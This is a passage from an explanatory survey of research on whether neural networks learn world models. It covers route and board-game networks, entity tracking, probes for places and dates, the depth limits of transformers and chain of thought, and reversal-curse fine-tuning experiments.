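A shortest route in this collection has about 40 steps, so with a detour probability of 1 per cent, roughly a third of routes contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much. A single detour therefore seems usually to have made the first network fail, even though a probe could nearly always read the current location from it. The network trained on random walks still completed 74 per cent of its routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

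The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the third network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. For comparison, the researchers inserted wrong directions at random into correct routes, until as many routes contained errors as in the network's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were probably not isolated errors in following a correct map.

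### How much depends on the threshold

The compression test is very strict. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked them after the other, and one direction on the wrong side of the threshold meant failure. If the continuations averaged 50 directions and each direction had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing the check, then

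$$1 - 0.999^{1500} \approx 0.78,$$

so 78 per cent of pairs would fail. A score of 50 per cent is compatible with a network that treats equivalent histories alike at almost every step.

The results also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run, lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raised the random-walk network's compression precision from 46 to 79 per cent, while its distinction recall was still 97 per cent. At 0.0001 per cent, precision reached 99 per cent but recall fell to 11 per cent, because the network also accepted illegal turns. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network is incoherent at every threshold, though at one of them it arguably comes fairly close to coherence, which the two networks trained on shortest routes never do.

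A probability threshold works especially badly for models trained on games between good players, because these models give legal but terrible moves very low probabilities. If the threshold is 1 per cent and such a move gets 1.2 per cent after one order of moves and 0.8 per cent after another, the test counts a compression error, even though the model may represent the same board both times.

This objection affects the results for Othello, where the Othello-GPT trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0 and a distinction recall of 27 per cent, while the one trained on random games scored 98 and 100 per cent. The objection does not apply to the detour test, which uses only the move that the model ranks first. Replacing 1 per cent of moves with random legal ones reduced the championship model's share of fully legal games from 100 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent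 reduced it to 5 per cent. The model trained on random games stayed at 97 per cent or higher even when half the moves were replaced. The championship model therefore did have a poor grasp of unfamiliar games.

The other model, which passed both tests of coherence almost perfectly, has the same design as the network in which researchers found the rules of thumb, and both learned from random games. A network can evidently work with local rules and still do this well on both tests.

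Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. But when two lists of clues left the same seatings open, it often accepted a further clue after one list and rejected it after the other. It treated the two lists consistently in only 21 per cent of such pairs (its compression precision). The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 53 per cent. The researchers tried five further clues per pair, so GPT-4 would score 21 per cent if it gave conflicting answers about roughly one clue in four. That is a high rate for such small puzzles, but far lower than the 79 per cent failure rate for pairs. The tests predate reasoning models.

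### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how a trained network generalises when it learns something new. They called their method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

For Othello, they randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 game histories, each labelled with the 0 or 1 of the board it led to. They then recorded the network's predictions for other histories, and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. A network that organises games by board should make the same prediction for two histories that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for histories that lead to different boards. Each of these two properties gets a score, where 1 is perfect and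 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. The same network with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not made it more likely to generalise by board. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it was trained only to predict the next move.

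But the random labels make this an odd task, because no simple combination of squares predicts them. The network has to recognise exact boards, and with 100 examples it may pick up on the order of moves instead. In one of the same paper's more natural tasks, the network had to learn which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 per cent if it had not. This task requires the colours of nearly all the discs, so the network trained on moves could use what it had learned about the board for a new purpose. The low scores on random labels therefore show that the network does not generalise mainly from the board, but they do not show that it fails to represent the board.

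### Kepler and Newton

The paper's best-known experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could do this in the seventeenth century by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

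$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the network had made the same step, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

They did this for five samples of solar systems and obtained five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The researchers concluded that the network relied on piecemeal heuristics. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with 10 of 450 force values filled in, without saying that these were forces. Most of the values the language models supplied were poor, although all three can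 surely state Newton's law. This is a failure to apply a known law unprompted, and it came from only five solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the original failure to the network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. On its internal map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned a law that depends on $r^2$.

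Liu and colleagues instead trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise added so that errors would not build up. When a network could see the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions a short time $\Delta t$ apart are enough to predict the next one, but only with the help of the acceleration $a_t$:

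$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A network restricted in this way has to compute something like Newton's force. With a longer view, it can fit the whole curve and predicts more accurately.

The experiment is simpler than the original, with one planet per system and the same sun throughout, and it uses probes but no interventions. Still, it weakens the inference that a network has no world model if it hasn't learned Newtonian mechanics. For a single planet and a known sun, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel determine the whole future path, just as position and velocity do. By the Myhill-Nerode criterion, a network that represents the ellipse correctly has a coherent state. But it lacks a representation that would help with other questions, such as what happens when a second large body appears. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a related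 limitation, that their method can only compare a network with a world model specified in advance.

### Newer tests on chess

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tests the chess boards that a model writes out by comparing the continuations they allow. The researchers gave GPT-4o the PGN records of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the position in FEN. Counting wrong squares is a crude way to grade the answers, because a board that is missing only a king is over 98 per cent correct but useless for working out what can happen next. The researchers therefore generated random four-move continuations that were legal on GPT-4o's board and calculated how many were also legal on the true board.

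This share fell quickly as games grew longer, from about 60 per cent in the shortest to about 1.5 per cent in the longest. For randomly chosen boards, it would have been about 0.08 per cent after five moves, so GPT-4o's boards contained a good deal of correct information. The measure magnifies errors, because a continuation counts only if all four of its moves are legal. Harang and colleagues accept that a model that fails this test may still be tracking the game, since it may make mistakes when writing the position down. They note that the wording of the prompt, or letting the model reason first, could change the results considerably.

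Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for the worst case. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every possible legal history. This definition needs no probability threshold and is a more modest goal than full coherence. They cite theoretical results showing that a learner can in principle learn from examples to produce only legal sequences, but cannot in general also learn to accept every legal sequence.

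Researchers trained 24 chess networks and had an adversary play White against each one. The adversary always played a legal move, choosing the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks always played legally. The network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when White played the network's own preferred moves, 67 per cent when White moved at random and 97 per cent against the adversary. An error rate measured in ordinary games is thus a poor guide to how easily someone can find positions in which the network fails.

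Training on random games produced the more reliable network in Othello, but not always in chess. Against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess made an illegal move in only 11 per cent of games. It had more training data, and it may also have checkmated its opponent sooner, which would have left it fewer chances to make an illegal move.

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their networks the board read by a probe has no causal role in choosing moves. In one experiment, the adversary chose moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible. All twelve networks trained on random games made illegal moves in fewer games against this adversary than against random play. However, the probes read the last layer, and Hazineh and colleagues had found that Othello-GPT no longer uses its board there. The same could be true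 of these chess networks, so the result does little to weaken the evidence from successful edits in earlier layers.

### No world model or an inaccurate one

A chess player who wrongly believes that a knight is on e2 instead of f3 will make mistakes that are consistent with each other, because they are all reasonable for a board with the knight on e2. A player with no picture of the game would make mistakes that fit no board. An incoherent model could resemble either player, and a single score for compression or soundness does not distinguish them, because one inconsistency is enough for failure in both cases.

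Detours are a more informative test. The taxi network trained on shortest routes usually failed after one unfamiliar turn, even though the taxi's location could be decoded from it. It behaved more like a store of routes with some ability to combine them than like a faulty map. The network trained on random walks recovered from dozens of forced turns, which is hard to explain unless it tracks the taxi's location. Its strange street map and compression errors are better described as inaccuracies in a world model. The Othello-GPT trained on random games had very few such inaccuracies. These networks were all transformers trained to predict the next token, so their differences must come largely from the data, particularly from whether it included enough unusual routes to the same state.

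The nearest equivalent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is Acher's match against an opponent that moved at random, which amounts to a detour on every second move. Although the games were short, a model that had only memorized familiar lines of play should have failed in many of them. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made no illegal move that Acher considered a real chess mistake.

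## State representations in models trained on ordinary text

When a network is trained only on game moves, nearly everything it has to predict depends on the board. Keeping track of objects helps much less in predicting ordinary text. A model can predict most words of a story set in a kitchen without working out where each spoon is, so it may never learn to. Researchers have tested this skill, which they call entity tracking, mainly with short texts in which objects move or change, because a program can compute the objects' true state from such texts.

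### Beakers, chests and keys

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), the first influential study, predates Othello-GPT. It examined BART and T5, two early language models trained on web pages, books and news, after fine-tuning them on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the coloured liquids in several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld texts are records of simple adventure games, in which a player might take the only key out of a chest. The chest is then empty, although the text does not state this.

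The models learned only to predict the next piece of text. A linear probe was then tested on recovering the facts that were true at the end, such as whether the second beaker contained two units of red liquid. The table gives the percentage of single objects and of whole situations for which the probe recovered every fact correctly.

| | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, single objects | TextWorld, whole situations |
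|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with fine-tuning | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning only, no general text | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Most of the improvement over random weights came from the earlier training on general text. But the figures for single beakers are less impressive than they look, because 62.7 per cent of beakers ended in the same state they started in. Later work attributed most of the probe's accuracy to such trivial cases, but they cannot account for all of it. Even if the probe was right about every unchanged beaker, it must also have been right about a third of the others.

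Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information. They took two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. They then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the other text, to represent a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. After this edit, T5 wrote a next instruction compatible with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unedited texts. The represented state therefore affected what T5 wrote, at least in a very simple world.

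The result does not carry over directly to models like GPT. In the Alchemy experiment, a beaker's final contents could be decoded from the activations for the words that described it at the start. This is possible in BART and T5 because their encoders process the whole input at once. GPT models process text from left to right, so their activations for an early word cannot reflect later events.

The models also had not learned everything about the state that would have helped them. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a further experiment with Alchemy that added the true state to the training text. This made the model better at predicting both the instructions and the state, which would be unlikely if it had already worked out the state by itself.

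### Boxes and computer code

In a harder test by Kim and Schuster (2023), each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2". The model has to state what each box contains at the end. GPT-3.5 models could do this to some extent, but GPT-3 and Flan-T5 could not. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because it had trained on large amounts of computer code, since predicting a program requires keeping track of the values of its variables. After they fine-tuned T5 on the task, it could handle new objects and longer sequences of operations. A model trained mostly on text could therefore learn to track objects, even though its original training had not brought out the skill.

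Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the role of code by comparing models with versions given further training on code. They separately scored boxes that no operation had touched, because a model can get those right by copying. The 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama model answered correctly for 97.9 per cent of untouched boxes and 4.3 per cent of the rest.

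Code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 and to Gemma. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama that had also been trained to follow instructions, correctly gave the contents of 64.9 per cent of the boxes whose contents had changed. Further training on mathematics had no consistent effect, though one of the mathematical datasets was less than a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code dataset. The code models had also trained for longer, so a comparison with models given the same amount of additional ordinary text would show how much of the gain was due to code.

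Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found the skill in much smaller models. They used templates to write short stories about people carrying up to four objects between places, then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong final locations. The accuracy of the Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million weights to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. The researchers report that the models reached human accuracy, which was 79.3 per cent, at 410 million weights. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion weights each, made almost no mistakes.

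Replacing the objects with invented words or implausible items made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually are. But the question was where one object ended up, and a model could often answer by finding the last place mentioned with that object. This shortcut is harder to use in Kim and Schuster's task, where the contents of a box can depend on several operations. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and apparently answered from memory, while the models had the text in their context.

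### Gathering the answer at the end

A model can list the right objects in a box without keeping a record of all the boxes as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether larger models keep such a record, and report most of their results for the 13-billion-weight Code Llama. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and the other to predict only whether it was in the box named in the sentence.

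For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The second set was right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the model applied the operations one after another, one would expect earlier layers to hold earlier contents of the box. The researchers looked for this order and did not find it. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant objects from all over the text once it reaches the question, rather than updating a picture of the boxes as it reads.

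Tang and colleagues then traced how this works. When the text puts a watch into Box 1, some parts of the attention mechanism link the watch to that box. When the model reaches the question, other parts find the earlier mentions of Box 1 and pass on where in the sequence its objects appeared, and later layers use this to retrieve the word "watch". When the text removes an object, the model instead attaches a tag that makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not only the one it left. The researchers used this to predict where the model would fail, confirmed the failures in tests, and corrected some of them by cancelling the tag.

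This looks very different from the board in Othello-GPT, but the tasks differ too. Legal moves in Othello can depend on any square, so a network needs the whole board at every turn, whereas a question about one box requires only that box. The failed probes are also weaker evidence than the successful ones. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs, while the network stored "mine" and "yours". Code Llama passes on an object's place in a sequence, so it may hold information about the other boxes in a form that probes trained on box numbers cannot detect. Tang and colleagues probed several other points in the text without better results, but this does not rule out a different encoding.

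### Chess boards in general-purpose models

No published study appears to have decoded a complete chessboard from the activations of a large general-purpose model. Doing so would give the most direct evidence on whether the findings from small chess networks apply to models like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The nearest equivalent is a test for broader properties of the board in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model trained on text. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that linear probes for the strategic situation scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear probe scored 0.75 before and 0.73 after. The training therefore did not make the strategic situation easier to decode, but these probes do not test whether the model represents the contents of each square.

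Even an accurate probe would not show whether the model uses its representation of the board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that representations built from a prompt may not be available for later predictions. It found that examples in the prompt can lead the model to use them.

Most researchers have instead asked general models to write out the board. In *ChessGPT* (2023), two ordinary language models had to convert game records to FEN, and their answers were less than 10 per cent similar to the true boards. The researchers' own models, trained on chess games and writing about chess, were better at tracking pieces. Harang and colleagues examined the boards that GPT-4o wrote out, partly because probes require access to a model's activations and are hard to transfer between models. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a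 benchmark of 10 million games, also tests whether a model can recover the exact state from the moves. Such tests cannot replace measurements of a model's activations, since errors may arise when the model writes out the board.

### Places and dates

The best-known map inside a text-trained model is of the Earth. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict their latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, but 36 per cent for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for dates explained 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died and 89 per cent in when songs, films and books came out.

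A probe could predict where places are even if the model had no map. If the activations contained only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its own training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left all the places in one country out of the training data and tested the probes on them. They measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, which would average 50 per cent for random guesses. Leaving out the country raised this error from 7 to 16 per cent. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

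They also found single neurons that respond to places or dates. Changing the activation of one such neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the model makes some causal use of dates, but the test is much smaller than the edits to thousands of board positions.

The more basic objection is that a map of known facts is not a model of how a situation changes. The location of Paris doesn't change during a text, so a model can store it in its weights and retrieve it when the name appears. The experiment did not require a model to follow events. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their representations are not a "dynamic causal world model" and call them ingredients of one. The study is more relevant to how models store facts, but it only tests whether probes can find a location from a name, which does not show that the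 model could find the name from a location.

### Tracking objects through a shuffle

Researchers can learn more about how a model follows changes from a task with no simple clues, such as a shell game, where an observer has to follow every swap to know where the ball is. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. They expected the models to use one of several methods, including a step-by-step method in which each layer applies the next rearrangement.

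They found two others. In the first, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into a single one, then combines the results, and so on:

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).$$

After $l$ layers, each position in the text can hold the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100. In the second method, the model first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which requires only counting and rules out half of the possible orders. It then narrows down the rest in much the same way as in the first method.

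Results from both probes and interventions fit what repeated doubling predicts. The share of sequences for which a probe could read the final order grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. The researchers also ran a model on two sequences that differed in the first rearrangement and copied activations from one run into the other. The deeper the layer, the longer the part of the text from which they had to copy activations to change the answer.

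Models using either method were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, though the first method generally worked on longer sequences than the second. Pythia models that were first trained on ordinary text mostly adopted the first method, while those trained from random weights mostly adopted the second.

In its early layers, a model that combines rearrangements in this way represents the effects of blocks of moves but not the current order, so a probe for the state would fail there even though the model later gets the right answer. But these models were trained specifically on the task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. The Code Llama results suggest that they may not when the text names each object that is moved, because looking up the names is easier.

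### The limit of a fixed number of layers

Repeated doubling needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, but a transformer has a fixed number of them. Each layer processes all the positions in a text at once, so the number of layers, not the length of the text, determines the longest chain of computations in which each step depends on the one before.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes the resulting limit using two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, as long as the number of components does not grow too fast. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, and most computer scientists believe it contains more, but nobody has proved this. Earlier work showed that, under realistic assumptions about numerical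 precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that do not write out intermediate steps support the same conclusion.

Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. If NC¹ differs from the class TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for swap sequences of every length. Tracking two objects is easy, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

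Merrill and colleagues proved that following a chess game can require solving the hard version of state tracking, in which five objects are repeatedly rearranged. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black can swap the pieces on a8 and c8 by playing a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap any other pair. Anyone who can always tell whether the rook is back on a8 can therefore solve the five-object problem. The moves are all legal if one ignores the draw-by-repetition rule.

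The proof requires UCI notation, which does not name the piece that moves. In PGN, a reader could find the rook in this example by looking for the last move marked "R". Merrill and colleagues accept that standard notation may make tracking easier. They also point out that Kim and Schuster's box task is not hard in this sense, so the limit does not explain why GPT-3 failed at it.

The limit is also irrelevant to most chess games, because it concerns sequences that can grow without end. A game of 100 moves by each side has 200 steps, which eight doublings would cover. Each doubling might take several layers, since combining blocks of chess moves is more complicated than combining shuffles, but the theory does not rule out a deep network tracking every game of ordinary length.

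Transformers may learn less in practice than they can express. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of problem, each with 60 possible states. For two of these, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, although circuits of fixed depth can solve one of the two. A recurrent network, which carries its state forward from each token to the next, needed only one layer at any length.

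### Why written steps help

A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through its layers. To follow five balls, it can write their order after every swap. In each pass, the model then only has to read the latest order and apply one more swap, which takes the same small amount of computation however long the sequence is. The number of dependent steps it can perform therefore grows with the amount of text it writes.

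*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can solve any problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the problem of the five objects, if the number of steps it writes out is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is much smaller. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that $T$ written steps allow a transformer to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ components can solve. In its experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy at tracking permutations, especially in networks with few layers. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

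A reasoning model can write down where the pieces stand after each move and continue from there. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote only moves, so it had to work out every position within its fixed number of layers. Writing more text overcomes this limit only if the text contains the intermediate positions, so the limit does not explain why GPT-4o played better when Dynomight had it repeat the list of moves.

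## Fine-tuning experiments on reversed facts

Unlike the chess and box experiments, the reversal experiments concern facts that a model has only in its weights. Researchers need to know that the training text stated a fact in only one direction before they can test whether the model can use it in reverse. Outsiders cannot check this for commercial models, so Berglund and colleagues relied mainly on invented facts, which they added by fine-tuning.

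### Invented people

For the main experiment in *The Reversal Curse*, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate pairs of fictitious names and descriptions, then divided the pairs at random into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that facts often appear both ways. Each sentence had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order.

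Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups and tested it on the facts that appeared in only one order in training, using ten new wordings per fact. They later repeated the test on a small GPT-3 model with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the correct one.

| Model and data | Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
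|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, 30 facts per group | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, 30 facts per group | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, 100 facts per group | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, 100 facts per group | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The lower scores for facts with the name first are partly due to the scoring. For those facts, the model had to reproduce a description, which is harder to match word for word than a name.

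An accuracy of zero can hide partial learning, because it takes only the model's most probable answer into account. The fine-tuning text had also taught the model that certain names follow descriptions, namely those from the group with the description first. These names could have displaced the correct one even if the model had linked it weakly to its description. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model descriptions from the name-first group and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data:

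$$\Delta = \log p(\text{correct name} \mid \text{description}) - \log p(\text{random name} \mid \text{description}).$$

Even a weak link should make $\Delta$ positive on average. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random ones, or about one chance in 35,000 and one in 29,000. If learning the fact had made the correct name ten times as probable, accuracy would still have been zero, but $\Delta$ would have risen by 2.3. The probability result is therefore stronger evidence than the accuracy result.

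The researchers ran this test on four sizes of GPT-3, with three runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. The correct name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of them, but this may reflect the particular names, since every run used the same 30 facts. With so few facts, the test could also have missed a small effect. Judging by the reported p-values, a single run would usually have detected a tenfold increase in probability but might have missed a doubling.

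Berglund and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that the models inferred the reversed facts without being able to recall them. The result also bears on this objection, because an inference that doesn't make the correct name more probable doesn't change what the model writes in answer to these questions.

### What the researchers tried without success

A negative result could come from a poor choice of training settings, so Berglund and colleagues varied them. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and further combinations on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and accuracy did not improve with the paraphrases, the 30 other facts shown in both orders, or the larger dataset in the table, which has 40,000 documents.

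"The Reversal Curse" also reports an experiment with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of numbers placed before the prompt. A Llama model trained this way on 30 versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington could complete new versions in the same order, with her name before her description. When the order was reversed, the model assigned her name no higher a probability after her own description than after an unrelated one.

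Another experiment replaced descriptions with instructions. The researchers trained some models on instructions in the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" and others on "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". One question was "What was your favorite book as a child?", and its answer was *Charlotte's Web*. Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to show the models how to apply the instructions. The researchers then tested the models on the other 100 questions.

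The Llama models answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when the instructions had put the question first, but less than 7 per cent when they had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers may not reflect learning, since a model can sometimes guess an answer that suits the topic. The failure therefore extends beyond sentences with "is", and a thousand worked examples were not enough to overcome it.

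### Relations that are not symmetric

Some readers objected that a model would be wrong to reverse every sentence of the form "A is B". In the comments on a Language Log post also titled *The Reversal Curse*, one reader pointed out that "Socrates is a man" does not mean that a man is Socrates. Others replied that "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" picks out one person, and that the definite article normally signals this. One of them added that always reversing "is" would be just as bad, because a system that reasons should distinguish the two cases.

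The probability test also answers much of this objection. Even if a model took "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer" to mean that he was one of several composers, his name should have become a more likely answer than a random name.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. If training presents a fact $A\,R\,B$, where $R$ is a relation, the fair test is whether the model can predict $A$ from $B$ under the inverse relation:

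$$A\,R\,B \;\Rightarrow\; B\,R^{-1}A.$$

The inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of". Swapping the names while keeping "is the mother of" would produce a false statement, and a model that accepted it would be wrongly treating the relation as symmetric.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study of how models learn relations, attributes models' failures to reverse facts mostly to the fixed order in which they read and predict text. It concludes that the main cause is not a failure to learn which relations are inverses of each other.

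### Biographies learned from scratch

Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts is very different from the training that gives a language model most of its knowledge. A model that has already learned from billions of sentences might memorise a small new set of facts as phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training networks from random weights on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

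They then trained the networks to answer reversed questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. For example, the networks had to name the person born on a certain date in a certain city. The networks were therefore trained on thousands of examples of the task itself, unlike Berglund's models in the main experiment.

Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Training the networks on five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name in every sentence, did not help. But after training on five shuffled versions per person, the networks correctly answered more than 96 per cent of ordinary questions, which gave the person's name. Accuracy on reversed questions improved only when the biographies gave some of the attributes before the name.

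Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the same result with data on up to 5 million people and with larger networks based on the Llama and Mistral designs. They concluded that generative language models cannot do this kind of search, "period". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since even their larger networks were small by commercial standards. But Berglund and colleagues had found no improvement in models with up to 175 billion weights, so there was little sign that size alone would help.

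Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it supplied the next one 65.9 per cent of the time but the preceding one only 0.8 per cent. They treat this result as an illustration. If GPT-4 had passed, it would have been unclear whether it had reversed the text or had seen the sentences quoted in the other order.

### Estimating the effect of single training texts

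Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached a similar conclusion without training new models. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability of giving a particular answer would change if a text were added to its training data. The researchers noticed that the texts that most influenced the answer "George Washington" mentioned the first president of the United States before Washington's name.

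One study used an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much training on different sentences about it would influence a model's prediction of the name. Reworded sentences had a strong influence as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence, and deleting everything about the presidency from it made no difference. The remaining influence therefore seems to have come from the name alone, which becomes slightly more probable whenever a model trains on it. The pattern was the same for an invented chemical substance.

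The order of the languages also mattered for translation. When the request was to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence at least tenfold, but in the one example they print in full, it fell by about a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English translation after it added little.

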